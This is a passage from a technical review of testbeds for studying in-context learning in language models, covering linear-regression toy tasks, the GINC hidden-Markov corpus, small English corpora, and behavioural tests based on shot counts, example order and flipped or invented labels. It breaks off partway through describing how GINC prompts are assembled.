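# Testbeds for In-Context Learning Between Toy Tasks and Full Language Model Pretraining

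## What gap are these testbeds meant to close?

In-context learning is a model's ability to improve at a task by using examples or other information in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Large language models show this ability in translation, question answering, arithmetic and other tasks. It is hard to study how the ability arises in these models because their training text is messy, nobody has a list of the tasks in it, and repeating a training run with one thing changed costs more than most research groups can afford. Researchers therefore build testbeds, which combine a training corpus, a model and a set of tests that are small enough to control and stand in for the larger system.

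Most controlled studies use testbeds that are very unlike language. Researchers train a small network on artificial problems, especially linear regression on random vectors, and measure how well it learns from examples. Three other designs lie between these toy tasks and full pretraining: synthetic corpora made of documents, small corpora of simple English, and pretrained models that researchers train further on synthetic tasks. Each restores something the toy tasks leave out but gives researchers somewhat less control.

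### A prompt with three names

A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It learns to do this in pretraining, when its developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights further using examples of one task, typically thousands or more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, could do many tasks from examples in the prompt without fine-tuning, sometimes about as well as fine-tuned systems.

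*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives a short example of few-shot prompting, which means giving a model several worked input-output examples before the question. The prompt has three lines: "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the unfinished "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". Each worked example is called a shot, so this prompt has two, and a zero-shot prompt has none. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 shots, as many as would fit in GPT-3's 2,048-token window.

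Xie and colleagues stress that such a prompt is improbable under the model's training text. A biography tends to move from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and it hardly ever jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". OpenAI also did not explicitly train GPT-3 to continue lists of this sort.

The two examples also contain nothing about Marie Curie. Her nationality has to be in the weights already, and the examples can only indicate that the answer should be a nationality. This is task recognition, which means using the examples to identify a task already learned in pretraining. Task learning means acquiring a new input-output mapping from the examples, as when a prompt pairs made-up words with made-up labels. Brown and colleagues deliberately chose terms that cover both. In their tests on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no examples and 71.2% in the few-shot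 setting, which suggests how much knowledge a model can retain from pretraining.

A hidden Markov model (HMM) generates a sequence by moving at random between hidden states and emitting a visible symbol from each. The next state depends only on the current one. An observer sees only the symbols and has to infer the states.

Transformers, the type of network used in all the language models named so far, have components called attention heads that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads account for most in-context learning, though their evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

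A checkpoint is the saved weights of a model at some point in training, from which further training can start. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) released 16 models with 154 checkpoints each: one from before training, ten from the first 512 steps, and one from every thousandth step after that.

### The linear-regression task

The standard toy task comes from Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For every training sequence a program draws a fresh vector w of 20 random numbers from a normal distribution. It draws a series of inputs x₁, x₂, … in the same way, each again a vector of 20 numbers, and computes the outputs f(x) = w·x, multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. The transformer receives x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂) and so on, and at each input it has to predict the output that comes next. Training minimises the squared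 error averaged over all positions:

(1/(k+1)) · Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ [ M(x₁, f(x₁), …, xᵢ, f(xᵢ), xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₊₁) ]²

Here M is the model's prediction. Since each w is used for only one sequence, the model can do well only by extracting information about w from the pairs in that sequence. Training on sequences that each consist of examples of one task is called episodic training.

The task is useful because the right answer is always known. With 20 unknown weights and no noise, 20 examples determine w, and least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear function, then makes no error. No method can do better on this task, so least squares serves as a baseline for any number of examples. Garg and colleagues' transformer, with 9.5 million parameters, had an error of 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always guessing zero scores 1.

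They could also rule out memorisation with a calculation. The model was trained on 32 million weight vectors, and using the best of them for a new sequence would still give an error of about 0.2. A model trained on only 10,000 distinct vectors did about as well as the original, although the best of those vectors would give an error of around 0.5. This calculation can't be done for GPT-3 in the nationality example.

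The same setup can be used to measure where the learned procedure fails. When Garg and colleagues took all the examples from one region of the input space and the question from another, the error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004. When they tripled the size of the inputs, it rose to 0.58, more than half the error from guessing zero. They interpret their results overall as evidence of linear regression "to some generality". Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, doubt that the small transformers they trained carry out anything like linear regression. All of these models had "boundary values" that limited generalisation, and training on a wider range of numbers moved the boundaries outwards but reduced precision. The result with tripled inputs is consistent with their doubt, and the more cautious reading seems better, namely that the model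 has a procedure that nearly matches least squares on inputs of the size it trained on.

The task's low compute requirements have also encouraged its use. *Is attention required for ICL?* (2023) recommends training from scratch on synthetic tasks, partly because this takes little compute and partly because public pretrained models differ in capacity, training time and data quality all at once. Researchers still use linear regression, and *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a May 2026 review, describes a rich body of theory built on it and its generalisations.

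### What the toy task leaves out

The largest difference from language pretraining is the episodic training. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the toy model trains on the same family of tasks it is later tested on, in sequences that always consist of pairs followed by a question. A language model's training text is not arranged that way. The toy task also has no documents, so its test prompts look exactly like its training data, whereas the list of names looks unlike a biography. Its inputs are continuous vectors and its answer is a single number, while a language model spreads probability over a vocabulary. Because there is only one family of tasks, the model never has to work out what kind of problem it faces. It also has no prior knowledge to retrieve, since it can learn during training that all its functions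 are linear, but w is new in each prompt. The toy task therefore studies task learning with task recognition almost entirely removed, whereas the Marie Curie prompt involves mostly task recognition and little task learning.

Some of this can be fixed within the toy format. Lin, Bharti and Lee (2025), in *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, note that real prompts usually include an instruction as well as examples. When they gave GPT-4 an English question with its Korean translation, then a second English question, it answered the second question instead of translating it. It translated the question once they added an instruction. Their synthetic version puts a list of candidate rules before the examples, which raises accuracy considerably. But the training is still episodic, and the list is a table of zeros and ones rather than an instruction in natural language.

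### Three choices about what to keep real

A testbed can come closer to language than toy tasks do, without full pretraining, by keeping only some features of real text. One option is to keep the structure of documents but not the words. In such a corpus, an unseen variable called the concept shapes a whole document, much as a subject shapes an encyclopedia article, and the model trains on ordinary next-token prediction. The best-known example is GINC, which draws its documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models. Because the experimenter still writes the generator and knows every concept in it, Xie and colleagues could test a model on concepts that no training document had used, which they say is difficult to do with large natural datasets.

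The experimenter loses direct control over the ability under study. The training sequences still use meaningless symbols but no longer consist of examples, so the model may never learn to use examples. If it fails, the cause could be the corpus, the size of the model or the length of training. The ideal answer is also harder to compute than least squares, because it averages over every concept, weighted by how well each one fits the prompt.

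Child-scale corpora consist of English text limited to the vocabulary or the quantity that a young child meets, as in TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The text still contains grammar, word meaning and some everyday knowledge, and a research group can afford to train many small models on it. But unlike toy tasks, it doesn't come from a generator with known settings, so researchers can't list the tasks it contains, change one hidden variable while holding the others fixed, or compute the best possible answer to a prompt. They can still filter the text or add to it and train again, but this gives them less precise control.

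The third design starts from a pretrained checkpoint and trains it further on synthetic data. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this with SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Experimenters can make the new data as artificial as they like, and the model still has the vocabulary, facts and habits of a real language model. But they don't control the original pretraining, so the model's behavior after the extra training depends on both the synthetic data and the hundreds of billions of tokens that came before it.

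Public training data eases the problem. Users of Pythia can reconstruct which text a model saw at each step, and Biderman and colleagues retrained some of their models over the last 7% and 21% of training with most pronouns made feminine, to test the effect on gender bias. This experiment changed a model's training history directly, but only the final part of it. Repeating the whole run would require training each model on about 300 billion tokens.

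The designs overlap. For example, the model in *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) trains only on synthetic sequences with generic dynamics and no language, but is tested on natural text.

### Emergence and resemblance

One question for every testbed of this kind is whether in-context learning arises without anyone training for it. In-context learning is emergent when it appears in a model trained only to predict the next token of ordinary documents, and directly trained when the training sequences were themselves episodes. The toy task cannot be used to study emergence, because its training objective is in-context learning. Xie and colleagues make the same distinction, writing that meta-learning systems "are trained to learn", while in-context learning emerges from pretraining.

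The distinction is partly a matter of degree. Brown and colleagues observe that a single stretch of pretraining text sometimes contains repeated sub-tasks. A web page that lists twenty words with their translations, for example, is effectively an episode. How much of GPT-3's in-context learning ability comes from such passages is an empirical question, and a corpus whose contents the experimenter controls is a good place to test it.

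Training on synthetic data does not always produce in-context learning. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) compared several artificial sources of training sequences on six in-context tasks. Training on sequences from a "universal prior", a very general distribution over patterns, produced little sign of in-context learning. A model trained on sequences from a probabilistic grammar was strong at associative recall (looking up a value paired with a key earlier in the prompt) but weak at most of the other tasks. Only the paper's own method, in which a generator of training programs improves alongside the learner, gave consistent gains on all six.

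Whether a model appears to learn in context can also depend on the measure. Brown and colleagues count correct answers on particular tasks, while Olsson and colleagues measure how much lower the prediction error is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Nearly any competent model of connected text will show this drop, since later words are easier to predict once the topic is clear. A small model trained on children's stories could show it and still gain nothing from worked examples.

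A pretrained checkpoint may already be able to learn from examples in its context, in which case that ability emerged before the experiment began. If the experimenter then trains the checkpoint on episodes, any improvement is directly trained, and it is hard to separate from the earlier ability without a comparison run on other data.

The other question is whether the ability, once present, behaves as it does in real models. Shen and colleagues show how easily the two questions are confused. Several papers had argued that in-context learning is a form of gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts weights in ordinary training. Some of them showed that a transformer with hand-built weights, or weights trained on episodes, can imitate gradient descent on the examples in its prompt. That does not establish that pretraining produces such weights. When Shen and colleagues tested LLaMA-7B, a pretrained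 model from Meta, on news classification, its output changed with the order of the examples, which would not happen if the model were running plain gradient descent on all of them at once. This does not rule out every learning algorithm, since some are also sensitive to order, but it does show that a result from a toy model needs a separate test on a real one. Garg and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their own work, leaving open how far such learning exists in large language models.

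A testbed that matches a language model's accuracy may still solve tasks differently. Yang and colleagues note that in ordinary evaluations a model can reach the right answer by copying the most similar example or by combining information from across the prompt, and it gets the same score both ways. They built prompts on which the two strategies give different answers and tested 17 models. Six clearly preferred the copied answer, eight the combined one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the split, since a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters copied and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion combined. Because language models differ in this way, a claim that a testbed behaves like one has to specify which model and which behaviour.

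## Which behaviours of real few-shot prompting should a testbed show?

A behavioural signature is a measurable pattern in how real models respond to few-shot prompts. If a testbed shows the same pattern, that is some evidence that it resembles a language model. The usual signatures involve the number of examples, cases where examples hurt performance, the order and format of the prompt, wrong or meaningless labels, and the split between task recognition and task learning. Researchers first described most of these patterns between 2020 and 2023, in GPT-3 and other models of its time. Newer models still show most of them, although some effects look smaller and others depend on how the experimenter builds the prompt.

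### Why base models are the fairer comparison

Most language models in everyday use are instruction-tuned, meaning that after pretraining, their developers trained them further on instructions paired with good responses. A base model has only been pretrained. Training on synthetic documents or simple stories normally produces a base model, so comparing it with an instruction-tuned model would mix the effect of the corpus with the effect of tuning.

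Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025), in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, say it is unfair to compare the scores of base and tuned models directly, for a related reason. A base model sees only a few examples of a task, in its prompt, while a tuned model has already trained on far more data from similar tasks. The researchers therefore tuned 90 models and looked at correlations instead. The tuned models' scores correlated significantly with the few-shot scores of the base models they came from, which suggests that findings about base models are still relevant to the models people use.

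Tuning also shifts the zero-shot baseline. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, zero-shot prompts described the task in words. A tuned model has been trained to follow such descriptions, so it may gain little from examples even if it is good at learning from them. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that instruct and chat models are also less sensitive to prompt changes than the corresponding base models. Many measurements from 2025 and 2026 come from tuned models. These help show whether a pattern persists, but they are poor numerical targets for a testbed.

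### Accuracy against shots and model size

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. For every test question they drew examples at random from the task's training set. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size in every setting, but it rose faster with examples than without, so the benefit of examples was largest in the largest models. They warn against treating this average as a rigorous measure, and the results for GPT-3 on single tasks vary a great deal:

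| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (factual questions) | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| StoryCloze (choosing a story's ending) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 |
| CoQA (questions in conversation, F1 score) | 81.5 | 84.0 | 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

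Brown and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 gained so much on WebQuestions because the questions or the style of the answers were unusual for it. If so, the examples taught it more about what an answer should look like than about facts. The reported few-shot scores are also slightly inflated. More examples were "usually but not always better", so where a task had separate development data, the researchers tried several numbers of examples and used the best. A testbed should report the score for each number of examples tried.

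Small models gain much less. In *Small Language Models*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested models of around 2 billion parameters on eight tasks and found that five examples improved performance by 2.1% on average. Gemma 2 gained most, at 4.8%, while LaMini lost more than 2%. Scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, a test of physical common sense, stayed flat for every model. Gains grew with size here too. A flat curve on an easy task is therefore normal for a real model of this size, and testbed models are usually even smaller.

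Among recent tuned models, smaller ones can gain more from examples than larger ones. *TextReasoningBench* (2026) compared prompts with zero and four examples on text classification. GPT-5.2 typically gained 1–3%, while the much smaller Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%. GPT-5.2 had little room to improve on SST-2, which involves classifying film reviews as positive or negative, because it already scored 95.31 without examples. The original pattern, in which larger models gain more, seems a reasonable target within a family of base models on tasks that none of them has nearly solved, but it doesn't hold for every pair of models.

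Longer context windows have since allowed prompts with hundreds of examples, but the evidence on what the extra examples add is less settled than the early curves. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) cites *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal et al., 2024) as showing that many examples can overcome a model's biases. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) cites the same work as showing that smaller models struggle to override a label's meaning even with hundreds of examples. Both could be right if the effect depends on model size. For now, a testbed with a long context window has no agreed many-shot curve to match.

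### When examples make the answer worse

GPT-3 did worse on LAMBADA with one example than with none. Brown and colleagues had turned the task into filling a blank at the end of a sentence, and they suggest that models need several examples to recognise this pattern. With the full few-shot prompt, GPT-3 gained about 10 points, whereas the smallest model lost almost 20. But their zero-shot prompt didn't use the blank, so part of the drop could come from the change of format. A testbed that reproduces the effect should use the same format with and without examples.

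Recent models also often do better with no examples than with a few, for reasons that vary. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that, for recent strong models, eight worked examples with reasoning steps were usually no better than none and sometimes worse. The examples mainly helped align the output format. *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, found that three examples hurt mathematical and scientific reasoning but helped most models with question answering and summarisation. Its examples gave only final answers, which probably discouraged the models from reasoning step by step. In *Absurd World* (2026), examples lowered accuracy on altered-world puzzles for nearly all models. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, fell from a perfect score to between 0.88 and 0.98.

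We can infer little from these results about a small model trained on hidden Markov sequences, because it doesn't reason aloud and so has no such reasoning for an example to suppress. Plain classification would be a more relevant case. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) gave five tuned models between zero and eight examples of AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics. Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 score of 0.907 with no examples, 0.635 with two and 0.785 with five. Llama 4 Scout also did best with none, but GPT-4o-mini improved from 0.845 with none to 0.897 with eight.

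The experiment is too limited to establish the U-shaped curve that Dwivedi and Soni propose. It used one task and 200 articles, and the examples always appeared in order of class. With one to three examples, at least one of the four topics has no example, although the instruction names all four. Liu's work on labels, described below, suggests that models tend to answer only with labels they have been shown, which could produce a dip at low shot counts and a partial recovery at higher ones.

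Liu also provides the closest thing to a recent example of base models doing better zero-shot than few-shot. The models completed short descriptions with "dog" or "cat". Without examples, accuracy was 90–100% for the Pythia, Llama and Qwen3-8B models tested. With eight examples in the control condition, it was 56% for Pythia-1B, 51% for Llama-3.2-1B and 86% for Qwen3-8B. The size of the loss is uncertain because the few-shot figures cover only test items whose answer is "dog", and Liu calls the control labels both "balanced" and "shuffled". Xie and colleagues also found cases where models trained on GINC did better zero-shot than few-shot.

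### Order and format

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao and colleagues, 2021) and *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) first argued that the order of examples matters. According to the summary of these studies in *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reordering alone could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and on tasks such as SST-2 and AG News some orders came close to the state of the art while others gave near-random accuracy. Zhao and colleagues also identified a recency bias, a preference for labels that appear late in the prompt.

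Li and colleagues measured the effect again in 15 models, from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters plus GPT-5-nano. For each task they made ten sets of examples and tested each set in ten orders, on 500 questions. If aᵢⱼ is the accuracy with set i in order j, then

order sensitivity = average over i of the standard deviation of aᵢ₁, …, aᵢ,₁₀

Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation of accuracy over the ten sets with the order fixed, averaged over orders. The average sensitivity was 0.0197 for order and 0.0225 for selection, so shuffling the examples changed accuracy nearly as much as replacing them.

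Both effects were much smaller than one might expect from the early reports. The smaller effects don't necessarily mean that models have become more robust, because the prompts differ too. Li and colleagues used at least eight examples, with two per class in classification. A standard deviation is also smaller than the gap between the best and worst results. If accuracies are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 2 points corresponds to a gap of roughly 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders.

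A different kind of test suggests that large order effects are still possible. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items to process together and placed items with different labels at chosen positions. The gap between the best and worst arrangements was at least 40 points for every model and about 90 for Llama 4 Maverick. The items were inputs, not worked examples, so the result doesn't measure few-shot order sensitivity. It does show that a deliberately lopsided order can reveal much larger effects than a random shuffle.

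Larger models tend to be less sensitive to changes in the prompt, but not always. In the Qwen2.5 family, order sensitivity fell from 0.0223 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.0119 at 7 billion, but in Llama 3 it rose from 0.0184 at 1 billion to 0.0277 at 8 billion. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* reports that prompt sensitivity falls with scale within a model series and drops sharply between zero examples and one. A testbed model that became more sensitive to wording after its first example would not fit that pattern.

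### Random, flipped and meaningless labels

Changing the labels in a prompt shows more directly what a model takes from its examples. Min and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels with random ones and found that accuracy on several classification tasks barely fell. They concluded that examples help mainly by showing the format, the kind of input and the set of possible labels. Yoo and colleagues replied the same year, in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, that the pairing of inputs and labels does matter under some conditions. Kossen and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, argue that models do use the pairings in the prompt, but that examples can't fully overcome the associations learned in pretraining.

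Random labels are a mild disturbance. If a task has two equally common labels, half of the random ones are correct by chance, so the prompt is noisy but doesn't demonstrate the opposite rule. Flipped labels do demonstrate it, because every positive review is labelled "negative" and every negative review "positive". An answer counts as following the prompt if it matches the flipped labels. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, found that large models follow flipped labels while small models keep answering according to what the label words mean.

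Krishna Kumar tested flipped labels on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. He counts a "semantic override" only when an answer matches both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can do that when every label has been changed, so the rate would be zero for any model. The rate of exactly zero that he found across thousands of predictions therefore does not support his main conclusion, that these models cannot override label meanings.

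He also reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 92.5% on SST-2 with eight correct examples. With eight flipped examples, 47.4% of its answers matched the true label and 52.6% matched the flipped one. On natural language inference, which has three possible labels, it followed the flipped examples only 24–27% of the time. By contrast, all the models tested in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), including some with around 1.3 billion parameters, learned flipped labels on tasks that depend on understanding a given passage. The meaning of the label words probably influences answers less on those tasks than in sentiment classification.

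Liu's experiments use labels that are uninformative in other ways. Liu gave six base models with up to 8 billion parameters eight examples that all had the same label, then a question whose answer was the other label. Accuracy fell to 12% or less in every model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 42% when one example had the other label and zero when none did. Liu also used nonsense labels drawn from a list of five, such as "foo" and "vex". The models then put 42–67% of their probability on the five nonsense words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the sensible answer. Liu calls this retrieval from the set of labels shown and argues that it contradicts the view of in-context learning as Bayesian inference over tasks. This argument seems too strong, because a Bayesian learner could reasonably infer from eight nonsense labels that the next label will also be nonsense. The finding is still useful as a signature,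 because the effect is large and takes little compute to test in a small model.

### A label-flipping example in numbers

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) describes a method for separating the influence of the examples from the influence of the words. For example, a prompt might contain twelve sentences, six about animals and six about food, each followed by a label. In the natural version, the labels "animal" and "food" have their usual meaning. In the flipped version, they are swapped throughout. The model must then label a new sentence about an otter. Following the examples gives "animal" in the natural version and "food" in the flipped one.

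For each version, the margin is the log-probability of the label the examples call for minus the log-probability of the other label. A positive margin means that the model prefers the answer the examples support. Call the margins N for natural and F for flipped. In the natural prompt the examples and the meaning of the words push the same way, and in the flipped prompt they push in opposite directions. If R is the push from the examples and P the push from word meaning,

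N = R + P and F = R − P, so R = (N + F)/2 and P = (N − F)/2.

The first two rows below are invented for comparison. The others are averages over four tasks of this type, which Gao and Gao measured in Qwen3 base models. The last column converts F into the probability of the examples' answer when only the two labels are considered, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ).

| Model | N | F | R (examples) | P (word meaning) | Examples' answer, flipped prompt |
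|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented: follows its prior | 3.00 | −3.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 5% |
| Invented: follows the prompt | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 | 95% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 49% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 53% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 59% |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 74% |

The two invented models give identical answers to the natural prompt, so an experimenter who used only correct labels couldn't tell them apart. When the labels are flipped, the models' answers differ completely.

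The real models lie in between. With flipped labels, the smallest, Qwen3 0.6B, performs close to chance because the examples and the word meanings influence it about equally and cancel out. It is not ignoring the examples, since that would give R = 0. Both influences are stronger in larger models, but the influence of the examples grows more, so P/R falls from 1.03 to 0.73. This agrees with the trend that Wei and colleagues reported, and describes it better than saying that small models cannot follow flipped labels.

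The calculation assumes that the examples influence the model equally in both versions. If examples have less influence when they contradict a word's usual meaning, R is an average of a higher and a lower value. The evidence also comes from one model family and short prompts. Still, the direction of the trend is clear, and it can be seen using only models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

In the same measurements, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3 4B had an R of 7.30 and a P of 6.75, both about 2.5 times as large as in the base model, while their ratio hardly changed. Judged by raw margins, the tuned model relied far more on its examples, but also far more on word meaning. Liu found that prompt format matters for tuned models too. They collapsed on identical labels under plain text prompts, but using the chat format for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reduced its gap to 18 points.

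### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, set out to separate task recognition from task learning. The label experiments suggest a way to do this with three versions of one prompt. With correct labels, the model can use both recognition and learning. Random labels keep the inputs, the format and the label words but give no reliable mapping, so any improvement over zero-shot must come from recognition. Invented labels, used consistently, remove the meaning of the label words, so the model can still recognise that the sentences are about animals and food but must learn from the prompt which class "foo" stands for.

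Krishna Kumar's data contain a striking example of the first kind. On QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 40.6% with no examples, 78.4% with eight correct ones and 71.6% with eight flipped ones. Examples with every label wrong still produced 82% of the improvement:

(71.6 − 40.6) / (78.4 − 40.6) = 31.0 / 37.8 ≈ 0.82

The model can't have learned the right mapping from those labels. The examples may have made the task clearer, or they may have corrected a bias toward one answer, since the zero-shot score was below chance. On AG News, however, examples with flipped labels cut the same model's accuracy from 76.0% to 43.9%. The share of the benefit that comes from recognizing the task therefore varies by task, even within one model.

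Invented labels such as "foo" and "bar" give cleaner evidence of learning because they have no connection with animals or food. With these labels, Gao and Gao's average margin rose from 0.32 in Qwen3 0.6B to 0.87, 1.62 and 2.43 in the three larger models, which reflects a growing ability to pick up a mapping from the prompt. Size is not the only requirement, since OLMo-2 1B did not learn the task at any point in its training, while the smaller Qwen3 0.6B learned it weakly. A testbed model that fails with invented labels might therefore resemble some real models of its size.

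### Turning the signatures into tests

A test needs a variable to change, a control that rules out the obvious alternative explanation, and a result that would count as a match. The tests below assume that the experimenter can train models of at least three sizes on the same corpus and compare them with a family of base models.

| Signature | What to vary | Control | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|---|
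| Gain from examples | Zero examples up to the limit of the window | Equally long prompts with examples of another task | The gain over the control grows with model size on tasks with room to improve |
| Zero-shot wins | Zero, one, two and more examples of many tasks | One prompt format throughout, with every label present where possible | One example does worse than none on some tasks, and accuracy recovers with more |
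| Order | Ten orders of each of ten sets of examples | The same orders with different sets | Order and selection sensitivity are of similar size |
| Format | Separators and layout, with examples unchanged | A repeat at zero and one example | Sensitivity drops after the first example and is lower in larger models |
| Random labels | Correct labels against random labels from the same set | A zero-shot prompt, and examples that all share one label | Random labels keep much of the gain on some tasks, while identical labels destroy accuracy |
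| Flipped labels | Usual labels against exchanged labels | Invented labels | R and P are both above zero, and P/R falls with size |
| Task learning | The number of examples with invented labels | Invented labels assigned at random | Accuracy beats the control, and the advantage grows with size |

Requiring a testbed to match exact numbers would be too strict, since real models differ so much from one another. The rule Gao and Gao use to compare circuits across models would work here too. They count an effect as replicated when it has the same sign, its interval excludes zero and the matched control stays within noise, and they allow its size to differ by up to about a factor of three. They also wrote down their predictions before several of the experiments and reported the ones that failed. This would be good practice for testbeds, because experimenters could otherwise keep changing the corpus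 until one of the signatures appeared.

The scoring method can create a false sign of one of these behaviours or hide a real one. Dwivedi and Soni's first scoring program looked for a label anywhere in the output, and correcting it roughly tripled some of Llama 3.3 70B's scores. Krishna Kumar's program discarded answers it couldn't parse, which were 12.9% of the zero-shot answers on AG News. If a model gives parseable answers more often after seeing examples, its accuracy may appear to rise when only its formatting has improved. For a small testbed model, it is safer to compare the probabilities of the permitted labels and to report separately how much probability falls outside them.

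The label-flipping test requires a training corpus that contains associations, because P measures how strongly associations learned before the prompt influence the model. English stories already contain them. A synthetic corpus needs symbols that are regularly paired across many documents, so that the experimenter can later swap them. Without such associations, P is zero by design, and the test can't show whether the model balances the prompt against its prior as real models do.

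### Why a rising curve is weak evidence

A behaviour is useful to the extent that unrealistic learners fail to show it. Accuracy that rises with the number of examples is therefore a weak test, because almost anything that learns will show it. Least squares improves with more examples of a linear function. A classifier can improve by copying the label of the most similar example, or just by picking up which labels are allowed. This last effect may explain one of Dwivedi and Soni's results, in which Llama 3.1 8B's F1 score for sorting news articles into four topics rose from 0.525 with no examples to 0.865 with one. A single article can't teach a model the difference between four topics, so the example must have helped it to give a usable answer or to recognise a task it already knew.

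Order sensitivity is only a slightly better criterion. It rules out plain least squares, which gives the same answer in any order, but a network that has not finished training may be sensitive to order just because it is unreliable. The finding that the order of examples matters about as much as their selection is more specific, though it comes from only one study.

The label tests distinguish learners better. In the linear-regression task of Garg and colleagues, replacing the outputs in the prompt with random numbers removes all information about w, which ruins the predictions of a model that relies on the examples. In real models, though, random labels are often nearly harmless. Reversing the sign of every output is the same as replacing w with −w, which is equally likely because the distribution of w is symmetric around zero. A model that has learned the task well will therefore follow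 the flipped examples as readily as the originals, which gives P = 0, as in the invented model that follows the prompt. None of the Qwen3 models comes close to 0.

High scores with invented labels need careful interpretation, because a toy model can score higher than a real language model. Gao and Gao trained a transformer with 3.4 million parameters on episodes in which arbitrary labels changed with every prompt. By the end of training its margin was near 10, compared with 2.43 for Qwen3 8B on their language tasks. The two tasks are not equally hard, but a high score with invented labels is not evidence of realism when the training sequences were themselves episodes. The score is more informative when the model was trained on ordinary documents, and still more so if the same model also shows a positive P that falls relative to R as model size increases.

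## How can a corpus of hidden Markov models give rise to in-context learning?

Xie and colleagues argue that next-token prediction on GINC can be enough to produce in-context learning, even though the corpus contains no worked examples. To predict a document well, a model has to infer which hidden concept generated it. By making the same inference about a prompt, the model can identify the task that the prompt's examples share.

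### Generating a document

Every hidden state in GINC has two parts, an entity and a property, each numbered from 1 to 10. An entity corresponds to a person such as Einstein, and a property to an attribute such as nationality or occupation. A table with ten rows and ten columns, the memory matrix, holds one token for each of the 100 combinations. The generator produces a document as follows:

1. It picks one of five concepts with equal probability. Each concept is a table of the probabilities of moving from one property to another.
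2. It picks a first entity and a first property, almost uniformly at random.
3. It looks up that pair in the memory matrix and writes down the token.
4. It moves to the next entity and, independently, to the next property. All concepts share one table for entities, which keeps the same entity at least 90% of the time. The table for properties comes from the concept.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the document has 10,240 tokens.

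Under one concept, a document might tend to give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation, and under another, the name, then occupation, then birthplace. The document would only occasionally switch to a different person.

The first column of the memory matrix holds a backslash for all ten entities, so this delimiter appears whenever the property is number 1, without a separate step to insert it. Each of the other 90 cells holds a token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50, 100 or 150 (a, b, … z, aa, ab and so on). With 50 tokens, each token fills nearly two cells on average, so a single token often doesn't reveal the hidden state. The training set has 1,000 documents, or about 10 million tokens.

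Xie and colleagues built each property table by averaging 100 random permutations with very unequal weights, which makes some transitions common and others rare. Each row and each column of the table adds up to 1, so all ten properties are equally frequent in the long run under every concept. A model can therefore infer almost nothing about the concept from token counts in a long document and can identify it only from the order of the tokens.

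### Assembling a prompt

The generator picks one of the same five concepts and one starting property for the whole prompt. For each example, it draws one of the ten entities uniformly at random, then runs the two chains until it has k tokens. The first k − 1 tokens are the input and the last is the output.

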